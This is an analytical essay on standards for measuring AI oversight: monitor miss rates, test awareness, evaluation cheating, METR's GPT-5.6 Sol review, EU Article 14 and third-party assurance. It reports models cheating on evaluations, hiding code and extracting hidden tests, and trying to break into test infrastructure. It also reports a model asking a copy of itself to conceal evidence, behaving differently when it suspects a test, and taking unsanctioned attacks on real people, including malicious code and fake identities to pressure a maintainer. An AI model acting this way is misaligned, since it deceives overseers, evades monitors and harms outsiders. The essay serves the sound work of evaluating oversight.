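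The usual answer is to put the duty in the law and the method in a document that experts can revise. The law might require developers to measure how often their monitors miss harmful behaviour, and the document would specify this year's test. Paskov and colleagues want roughly this from their taskforce, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also concluded that regulation must become more flexible.

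Flexibility also makes the standard easier to weaken, because companies will lobby whoever revises it, and technical changes attract less attention than a vote in parliament. If a revision lowers the number of staged attacks from 500 to 50, few people outside the field will notice, even though the results become far less certain. Requiring the experts to publish their reasons and the comments they receive from companies would at least leave a record.

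### Passing on paper

A company may also satisfy a rule without improving its oversight. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

A law on AI oversight could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it requires audits only for agents that act "without human approval". A company could add an approval button, and an employee might click it 500 times a day without reading the proposed actions. The agents would then be exempt from audits, although oversight of them had barely changed. It would be safer to define the law's scope by what an agent can do, such as delete customer records or move money, and have the auditor test whether the person approving these actions ever stops a bad one.

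The Center for Democracy and Technology warns more generally that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important ways risks arise. For oversight, this could mean a regulator demands ever better detection rates but neglects how staff respond to the flags.

The system could also neglect the harms that affect people most. A developer's monitors might reliably catch an agent that tries to copy its own weights but have no way to detect one that wrongly rejects thousands of benefit claims. Public authorities are better placed to spot such harms than a specialist evaluator, who may never meet the people affected, because they hear from those people through complaints, courts and elected representatives.

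Finally, assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects the public, especially if a certificate brings legal benefits, as some proposals for independent verification organisations would allow. If a regulator accepts a certificate based on a two-week review, the certificate might help the company defend itself against a claim by someone harmed by an unmonitored agent. A law could prevent this by limiting any legal benefit to the systems and dates the auditor examined, and by withdrawing the benefit if the company had kept relevant incidents from the auditor.

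## Whether a test score shows how oversight works in real use

Laws, audits and embedded evaluators all depend on staged tests, and a company needs its test score to predict roughly what its monitor will catch in real work next month. People who favour shared technical tests think a careful test can predict this. Those who would rather assess the whole company have some reason to doubt it, since UK AISI itself describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

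A good score can mislead if the test had too few independent trials, if the model detected signs of a test or cheated on it, or if the testers put in too little effort.

### No misses in 300 trials

Suppose an evaluator stages 300 attacks and the monitor catches every one. A monitor that really misses 1% of attacks would still get this perfect result about one time in twenty:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At 95% confidence, the evaluator can therefore rule out only miss rates above about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss, which is expensive if a skilled person has to write each attack.

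This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. A tester can reach 300 trials with much less work by running 30 tasks ten times each, but those trials are not independent. Suppose the monitor cannot follow attacks written in one unusual programming language, and 5% of real attacks use it. Thirty randomly chosen tasks have a 21% chance of including no such attack, and repeating each task ten times doesn't change that. With 300 different randomly chosen tasks, the chance is about 1 in 5 million.

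Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of trials:

effective trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (runs per task − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if two runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if they always give the same result. For 30 tasks with ten runs each and no misses:

| Correlation | Effective trials | Highest miss rate still plausible |
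|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

The evaluator can't tell from a perfect score which row applies, because every run had the same result. The cautious choice is to count only the 30 tasks and report that the miss rate could be nearly 10%. Repeated runs can still show whether a monitor catches the same attack every time, but they are a poor substitute for new attacks.

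### Models that suspect a test

More trials will not help if the model behaves differently in tests than in real use. In one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reports. In another case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

A model can consider the possibility of a test and then dismiss it, so the 96% does not mean that Mythos 5.2 believed it was in a test that often. The figure also comes from a single test. But *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic also found the model voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic had already reported a significant rise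 in voiced awareness for an earlier model, Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Anthropic also looks for signs that a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each transcript from the company's behavioural audits, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model seems to have treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures from the company's system card and objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

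Readers who know only that 43% of transcripts show an effect can't tell whether to raise or lower their estimate of how often the model misbehaves. A tester can get closer to an answer by running the same scenario with and without a clue that it is a test.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a setting that offers the model a tempting chance to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and few tests announce themselves so plainly. Still, a fivefold change from one sentence is a good reason to make this comparison standard.

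A monitor's score could rise or fall if the agent suspects a test. The agent may not attack at all, which leaves the monitor with little to catch. It may also write less. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI found agents produced much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. This could make a monitor look worse in the test than in ordinary use. But an agent that thinks nothing real is at stake may not bother to hide an attack, which would make the monitor look better.

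Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. During the UK AISI cyber test that harmed outsiders in July, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of its task in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

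Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible, because otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any bad result by citing a mention of testing in the model's reasoning. Good behaviour deserves less trust when the model suspects it is being tested. AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but added that it could not rule out that test awareness affected the result and that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios.

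More realistic tests are a partial remedy. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes test setups whose transcripts older Claude models could not reliably tell from real deployment data. The accompanying study by Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, treats the ability to tell tests from deployment as something to measure separately. Mythos 5.2 might recognize setups that the older models could not, so testers would have to repeat the check for each new model. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators also need access to a model's internals, because reading its chain of thought cannot reveal test awareness that the model never writes down.

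### Cheating on the test

UK AISI defines cheating as using a shortcut that the task prohibits or puts out of scope. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI's analysis of its cyber tests, found that every model examined tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, or probed the testing software for the answer. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks training methods matter more than raw ability.

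A faulty setup had made one model's task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing infrastructure, and set off a security alert. The institute reports that the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against a less secure system.

Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. Models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often didn't mention cheating, and sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. The institute therefore used an AI monitor to find cheating and had people review transcripts. It calls the rates lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

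Reviewers can be fooled too. When graders marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice first skimmed the transcripts and thought the graders were wrong. A closer look showed that the model's descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from those in its code.

In a test of oversight, an agent might claim to have switched off a security log when it had only edited a copy. If the monitor doesn't flag this, the evaluator could wrongly record a missed attack. A flaw in the test can also raise a monitor's score. If the attack recordings all have longer file names than the harmless ones, a monitor could separate them by file name alone and would then do badly on real traffic. Evaluators should read a sample of the monitor's correct answers as well as its mistakes.

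### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case of cheating spoiling a measurement. OpenAI later used this model as the monitor in its tests of Astra.

METR had fairly good access. OpenAI provided the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), and the raw chain of thought. It also provided a guide to setting up its Codex harness, and updated answers to the main claims in the questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report.

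The terms were more restrictive, because METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. According to METR, both sides understood informally that the review was meant to catch confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, though it defended the arrangement as a useful way to try out methods.

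When METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon with its Time Horizon 1.1 suite of software tasks, it detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same simple agent harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR thinks its prompts and the wording of the tasks may also have affected how often Sol cheated.

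The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

To choose a row, METR would have had to know whether Sol could have solved each task honestly. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that it could not, although a model may take a shortcut on a task it is able to do. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval in the middle row extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

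METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. It concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Publishing all three numbers was the right decision, and a standard should require it in such cases. However, METR's final judgement rested partly on scores from the company under evaluation.

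OpenAI's internal monitoring found incidents in which Sol misbehaved, and OpenAI shared them. METR found this reassuring because a company that notices cheating and concealment would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

This inference works best for misbehaviour that a model hardly hides, but some of the reported incidents involved Sol trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It added that traditional pre-release tests cannot settle this, because doing so takes deep access to a company's internal systems. A fall in incidents therefore shows that oversight has improved only if someone has separately checked that the monitor still catches them.

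### Too little effort

Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* that a monitor's measured miss rate can rise greatly when testers attack it harder. A low miss rate can therefore mean that the monitor is good or that the attacks were weak, and readers can't tell which unless the evaluator describes how hard the testers tried.

Effort can also distort a score in the other direction. If testers keep adjusting their attacks on the same cases that they use for the final score, they may find tricks that work only on those cases. In July 2026, government institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed *Best Practice*, a document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It recommends that evaluators keep three separate sets of test items: two to five items for early exploration, typically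 70% to 80% of items for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. Evaluators should not look at the last set until they have finished tuning.

Those shares can leave a test of oversight with too few scenarios for its final score. An evaluator with 300 attack scenarios might use 225 for exploration and tuning, leaving 75 for the final score. Catching all 75 attacks would rule out only miss rates above about 4%. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of each set usually matters more. An evaluator who wants to support a low miss rate would do better to fix the size of the final set first and then write as many extra scenarios for tuning as the budget allows.

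### Reporting rules

The International Network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The network takes three design principles from it: results should be comparable across models and dates, tests should resemble real use as far as practical, and costs should stay under control. STREAM, a separate standard for how developers report evaluations when they release models, started with chemical and biological tests.

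None of these was written for oversight. The network's document covers automated tests of what a model can do, and leaves out tests of safeguards, of agents and of how likely a model is to misbehave. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. The network notes that many of its practices apply to agents too, and the AI Security Institute says that members will pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance. Adapting the existing rules is a reasonable start:

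| Problem | What the network recommends | What an oversight test should add |
|---|---|---|
| Too few or related trials | Varied items, a calculated sample size, repeated trials and a stated uncertainty | Separate counts of scenarios and runs, with an interval that treats repeats as related |
| Test awareness | Report any awareness the model expresses and discuss its effect | The detection rate with and without a clue that it is a test |
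| Cheating | Secure sandboxes, no unnecessary internet access, automated scans and human reading of transcripts | The score under each reasonable treatment of the cheating |
| Too little effort | Records of every setting tried, and separate data for tuning | The time and money spent on attacks, and whether misses were still rising at the end |

The network also wants evaluators to state the purpose of a test and define what they are measuring before they start. It asks them to keep full logs, check AI judges against human judgements on a representative sample, and record whether safeguards were on. The result of a monitor test depends heavily on the AI judge, because a judge that wrongly labels harmless runs as attacks will make the monitor seem to miss attacks.

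The version tested and the date of testing also matter. When METR (2026) published a summary of its Mythos 5.2 evaluation on 9 November, it said that its observations dated from 23 September and gave the name its other report uses for the snapshot it tested. Readers could then see that METR's later assessment of research at Anthropic drew on much more internal information. An evaluator testing a monitor should name the versions of both the monitor and the agent, because a company can change either without changing the other.

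### A model statement of results

The statement below shows how an evaluator could fit these rules onto one page. The company, the monitor and all the figures are invented.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The monitor flags attempts by the company's coding agents to switch off security logging. |
| Decision | Whether agents may change live servers without human approval. Before the test, the company set a maximum miss rate of 2%. |
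| Systems | Monitor version 4.2 and the October version of the coding agent, as in daily use on 2 November 2026, with all safeguards on. |
| Evidence seen by the monitor | The agent's actions and full reasoning, after each run ended. |
| Trials | 300 different attack scenarios, with one run each. The testers prepared their attacks on 100 other scenarios. |
| Exclusions | The agent refused in 24 runs and only pretended to attack in 6, which leaves 270 attacks. |
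| Misses | 8 of 270, or 3% (95% confidence interval: about 1% to 6%). |
| False alarms | 30 of 3,000 harmless runs, or 1% (interval: 0.7% to 1.4%). |
| Effort | Two testers worked for three weeks and spent $20,000 on computing. On the preparation scenarios, misses rose from 1 in the first week to 4 in the third, so a stronger attacker would probably do better. |
| Cheating | Staff read every missed run and 50 others. The monitor flagged none of the 6 pretended attacks. Counting them as misses would raise the miss rate to 5%. |
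| Test awareness | The agent mentioned a possible test in 81 of the 270 attacks. The monitor missed 2 of these and 6 of the other 189, too few to compare. Nobody measured unspoken awareness. |
| Terms | The company paid for the test and checked the text for confidential information. It removed nothing. |
| Not tested | How staff respond to flags, other kinds of harm, and how often agents attack without instructions. |
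| Valid until | The company changes the monitor or the agent, or 2 May 2027 at the latest. |

A company could truthfully advertise this result as "97% detection". But the statement shows that the monitor failed the company's own requirement. The monitor could have missed at most one of the 270 attacks and still shown, at 95% confidence, a miss rate below 2%.

The row on the decision follows a recommendation from the French institute for AI evaluation that evaluators first work out what the result will inform and which results would change the next step. Writing down the 2% limit beforehand also makes it much harder for the company to decide afterwards that 3% was good enough.

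The rows on exclusions and effort are the most likely to be cut from a shorter version because they look like technical details. But they cover the easiest ways a company could raise its score without improving its monitor, such as excluding inconvenient runs or hiring less experienced testers.

### Comparing scores with later incidents

Good reporting makes a score easier to interpret, but only real cases can show whether the score predicts how well oversight works in use. An evaluator could publish a prediction, such as a miss rate of 3%, and later compare it with the incidents that come to light. The comparison has to include incidents that people found without the monitor, through employees, customers or security logs, because counting only what the monitor flagged would make the miss rate zero by definition.

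Suppose ten real attempts are discovered in a year. If the 3% miss rate holds in real use, the monitor has only about a 3.5% chance of missing two or more of them, so two misses would be strong evidence that the test understated the miss rate. If the monitor missed none, its real miss rate could still be as high as 26%. A few incidents can therefore discredit a score but do little to confirm it. Ten companies that pooled 100 incidents without a miss could lower the upper limit to about 3%, provided they used similar monitors and counted incidents in the same way.

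Even pooled figures would be too favourable if some incidents went unnoticed. Companies can reduce this problem by keeping old transcripts and searching them again with better tools. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search. In July the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during tests. The scan had left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic discovered these in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them.

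Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The first search failed because it covered too little, so the wider one is much more convincing, though Claude may share blind spots with the models whose transcripts it reviewed.

Companies could also test oversight before an incident occurs by placing harmless staged attacks in ordinary work without telling the staff who review flags. The agent would be working in a real environment, so it should have fewer reasons to suspect a test. The company would also find out whether anyone responded when the attack was flagged. Such drills need strict limits on what the agent can reach, as UK AISI's own incident showed.

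If monitors with better scores also miss fewer real incidents over several generations of models, there would be a strong case for making a shared score central to a standard. But if companies whose monitors score 97% keep learning about serious incidents from employees or outsiders, auditors should give much more weight to the incident record. The incident reports that California and New York require could supply some of the evidence, provided developers have to state whether a monitor flagged the behaviour and how long that took.

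## Whether one standard can serve developers and other organisations

A hospital could fill in only part of the model statement in the previous section, because it buys its AI from a vendor and so cannot inspect the model's internals and may never see a chain of thought. Its main check is usually a doctor who looks at each output, and it worries more about a missed diagnosis than about an agent that switches off a security log.

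A bank that scores loan applications with AI has much the same view of the system, with the added problem that it learns whether accepted applicants repay their loans but never whether rejected applicants would have. Its records don't show which rejections were mistakes, so the bank can look for them only by having someone reassess a sample of rejected applications.

A standard that only developers could meet would miss much of the oversight that affects the public, but making it achievable for any hospital might mean leaving out the most informative tests of developers.

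### What a deployer can see

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) collects practitioners' complaints about monitoring AI after release but sets no requirements. The report, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

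The complaints show that deployers lack information about the model and its training data, while developers don't know how customers use a model unless the customers monitor that use and tell them. Privacy law can prevent a deployer from sharing its logs, because they may contain personal data.

Coverage is also harder to establish at other organisations than at a developer. Logs are often scattered across several systems, and employees may use AI through personal accounts even when their employer provides an approved tool. If a hospital's staff ask the approved tool 1,000 questions a week and ask chatbots on their own phones another 250, logging every question to the approved tool would cover only 80% of the total.

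Workshop participants also said that it was often unclear what to monitor or what to do after finding an anomaly. One complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Participants raised a wider range of problems with human factors than with the other categories, but the literature gave human factors relatively less attention, which is a serious gap for organisations that rely mainly on a person to check the system.

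Even so, a deployer could reasonably report several things without any help from its vendor:

- which AI systems its staff use, with an estimate of unapproved use
- how each system normally performs, and how large a change triggers a review
- who receives warnings, and what they must do next
- how it learns that the vendor has changed the model

For example, suppose a tool normally flags 8% of a hospital's head scans for possible bleeding. The hospital could decide in advance that if the share stays below 6% for two weeks, a senior radiologist will check a sample of unflagged scans to find out whether the tool is missing bleeds or the patients have changed.

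### The Dagstuhl framework

The most developed account of human oversight, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when necessary. Oversight works if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

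The Dagstuhl definition of human oversight is narrower than oversight as developers practise it, where software does most of the monitoring. Under the definition, a monitor that blocks an agent automatically is a tool that supports human oversight, and a person must still be responsible for it.

The framework describes three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. In a handover, a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, a person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. Synergy means that people and AI together do better than either would alone, which requires people to fix wrong outputs without changing correct ones.

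Suppose an AI tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. One doctor corrects 35 of these errors but also overrides 20 of the 950 correct readings, which leaves 35 errors in total. Another doctor corrects the same 35 but overrides 40 correct readings, which leaves 55 errors, more than the tool made by itself. A hospital that measured only how many errors its doctors caught would rate the two doctors equally.

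Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people look for evidence of a problem among many harmless cases. A human reviewer therefore has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, just as an AI monitor does. This similarity is the best reason to think developers and hospitals could share part of a standard.

The framework also sets out three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervening. It does not specify how to evaluate effectiveness, so the measures below are only suggestions.

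| Precondition | Question | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | Do reviewers get the right information in time? | Share of past errors for which a warning sign was on the reviewer's screen |
| Reviewers detect it | Do they notice the relevant signs? | Share of planted errors they flag |
| Reviewers interpret it correctly | Do they understand what the signs mean? | Agreement with an expert panel on flagged cases |
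| Reviewers are able to act | Do they have the authority, skill and willingness? | Share who stop the system in an unannounced drill |
| Intervention is feasible | Is there a workable action in this situation? | Time from the decision to a safe halt, and the cost of the delay |

One reviewer can't do all of this, so the framework divides oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. In its hiring example, an AI system scores applicants from recorded interviews, but poor sound makes its transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language isn't English. A hiring manager who sees one applicant at a time might notice bad audio but could miss that a whole group is at a disadvantage, because each person's score could look plausible. Technicians can compare scores across groups of applicants, and compliance officers decide whether a reported pattern is unfair.

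The seminar's participants turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave problems to the other. The result is useful, but the exercise was done on paper and doesn't show that organisations using the template have fewer accidents.

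### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. It probably doesn't cover a developer's internal coding agents, even though most monitoring research focuses on them.

The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds the necessary measures into the system, specifies measures for the deployer to put in place, or does both. As appropriate to the risk and setting, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

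- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under the law.

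The Act as passed set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses. Because the supporting standards were late, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay this to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. An organisation may need to check which date applies to its system.

The standards are late partly because "effective" is hard to define. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, Langer, Lazar and Baum wrote in April 2025 that European and international bodies were still drafting the standards, and expected compliance tests to fall somewhere between checklists and experiments. A checklist might cover whether reviewers have had training and whether there is a stop button. An experiment would measure how many errors reviewers catch while overseeing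 the system for a set time.

Checklists are cheap to administer, but a hospital could satisfy every item while its doctors approve whatever the tool suggests. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) links the duties to override and stop a system to causal power and self-control. A stop button gives a doctor causal power, but at the end of a 12-hour shift the doctor may lack self-control, and inspecting the button would not reveal this.

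Experiments give better evidence, but Langer and colleagues warn that they require time and expertise, and that results from one setting may not hold in another. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the answers are unclear. This seems too lenient for high-stakes uses, because clear answers may still be weak evidence of whether anyone catches errors. Langer and colleagues also point out that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

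### Whether reviewers catch errors

Physicians often fail to reject bad advice. Gaube and colleagues cite *Do as AI say* (2021), an earlier experiment with the same first author. In it, 265 physicians each reviewed eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice that was wrong in two cases. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI.

| | Radiologists (138) | Internal and emergency medicine physicians (127) |
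|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis in both cases with bad advice | 28% | 42% |
| Right diagnosis in both cases with bad advice | 28% | 17% |

Diagnoses were significantly less accurate when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but this scepticism didn't protect them from its mistakes. Some physicians might have got these cases wrong without any advice, so the table doesn't show how many errors the advice caused. Still, having a qualified person in the loop does not guarantee a high detection rate.

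A hospital could run a similar test on its own staff. It might plant 30 wrong AI readings in ordinary work over several months, with a second doctor ready to correct each one before it affects a patient. If reviewers catch 24, their detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%. That estimate is imprecise but much better than none. Ten hospitals with the same tool could pool 300 planted errors and narrow the interval to about 75% to 84%, but the pooled rate could hide one hospital where reviewers catch very few.

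The planted errors need to be rare. The real error rate might be one in 200, and if one reading in five is wrong, reviewers will soon become suspicious of everything. People are also bad at staying alert through long periods of passive monitoring, as Gaube and colleagues note, so a half-hour exercise would probably overestimate how well they perform. The hospital should repeat the test after major updates to the tool, and perhaps every year anyway, because reviewers can lose the skills they need for oversight when AI does most of the work.

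### A prototype for outside assurance

Few hospitals could get METR or a government institute to check all this. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that an ordinary assurance firm might use. The assessor first identifies the people responsible for each stage of an AI system, from deciding to build it to monitoring it in use. The assessor then interviews them, collects documents and data, and grades both the process and its outcomes on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

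The final report gives the whole system one of four grades:

1. The assessor did not get enough access to judge.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, without evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

The first grade is useful for deployers. If a vendor refuses to explain how it tested a hospital's diagnostic tool, the assessor can report that refusal without guessing whether the tool is good. Prospective customers would also learn something about the vendor from the refusal.

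Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems. At a large private firm, they interviewed four people about a tool for tagging business documents. The project's leaders had pushed for AI with little evidence that it would work, and the designers had not properly consulted the intended users. One designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a tool to help allocate housing. One end-user wanted to know how the model's outputs later affected people but had no way of finding out, an oversight failure that testing the model would not have revealed.

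The pilots are early evidence that the interviews can uncover real problems. They don't show that the grades are accurate, because the researchers collected no data on the systems' outcomes, such as performance records. Six outside experts thought the method was broadly sound, but they had seen only a ten-minute presentation. One called it too high-level, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Some also wanted changes for organisations that use another company's model, as most deployers do.

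The method also gives its subcategories equal weight, but some oversight failures should be decisive. A bank with excellent documentation shouldn't earn a respectable grade if nobody can halt its loan system.

Getting organisations to take part may be harder than fixing the rubric. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. The accounting and consulting firm PwC, which could sell such services, helped to fund the research through a university centre.

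### Whether evaluators should meet the standard too

The UK AI Security Institute's summer incident suggested that evaluators need good oversight of their own, and its details show what the standard's measurements might reveal.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

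The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. But detection took up to three days and relied on general security monitoring, because the institute was not monitoring the agents as they worked. A report that gave only the response time would have made the institute's oversight look better than it was.

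One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. A monitor that reads each run separately could easily miss this kind of cooperation, so an evaluator's tests should include attacks spread over several runs.

Anthropic notes that, under the tighter controls that followed, the AI Security Institute (AISI) no longer allows open internet access by default in its cyber tests, and staff have to justify granting it. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. That requirement will matter more with newer models. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

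METR's problems in 2026 came from human attackers, but they exposed similar weaknesses. In February, METR (2026) described strict controls on its systems, including approved devices for most services. In March, a researcher ran agents on a personal cloud server outside those systems. A flaw in the researcher's AI-written app silently turned off the login, and an attacker asked one of the agents for its access key. The attacker used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits, according to METR (2026).

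METR didn't notice the theft sooner because its own tests use huge amounts of computing and produce many odd errors, which made the theft look like ordinary work. The incident involved a coverage gap and too many false alarms, which can also defeat a developer's monitoring. The stolen key gave access only to public models.

In May, METR accidentally exposed a database that was supposed to hold only non-sensitive results but also contained some sensitive model data. An outside researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR believes attackers probing its systems at the time did not get in. It has since hired a security lead, expanded its logging and added spending alerts where possible.

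Evaluators should meet the parts of a standard that apply to the work they do. An evaluator that only reads a company's documents mainly needs good information security. An evaluator that runs agents without safeguards should also report how many runs it monitors live, how quickly it can stop them, and what the agents can access.

### One standard, separate standards or a common core

A single standard would make results easiest to compare, and a small deployer wouldn't have to work out which rules applied to it. But the standard would have to either require tests of written reasoning, which most hospitals can't run, or drop them and lose some of the best evidence about a developer. Participants in the NIST workshops found that common tools are hard to build because monitoring metrics vary so much between uses.

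Separate standards would fit each setting better. Banks have long had their own guidance on model risk, such as SR 11-7 in the US, and some of the experts Kim and colleagues interviewed thought a sector-specific process would make companies more willing to take part. But the standards' definitions would diverge. A vendor might report coverage as a share of agent runs while its hospital customer reported it as a share of patients, and nobody could trace a problem from one report to the other.

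A common core with additions for each setting looks like the best choice, because the basic measures carry over well:

| Measure | Developer | Hospital or bank | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of agent runs monitored | Share of AI-assisted decisions under review, including unapproved tools | Share of test runs monitored live |
| Detection rate | Staged attacks caught | Planted errors caught | Staged out-of-scope actions caught |
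| False-alarm rate | Harmless runs flagged | Correct outputs overridden | Permitted actions flagged |
| Response | Time to stop an agent | Time to correct an output or suspend the tool | Time to stop a test |
| Missed incidents | Carries over | Carries over, with complaints and later outcomes as evidence | Carries over |
| Monitorability from reasoning | Applies | Applies only if the vendor shows the reasoning | Applies with suitable access |
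| Silent problem-solving and control over reasoning | Applies | Relies on the developer's results | Can test these for a developer |
| Errors across groups of people | Depends on the product | Essential for many uses | Rarely relevant to its own tests |

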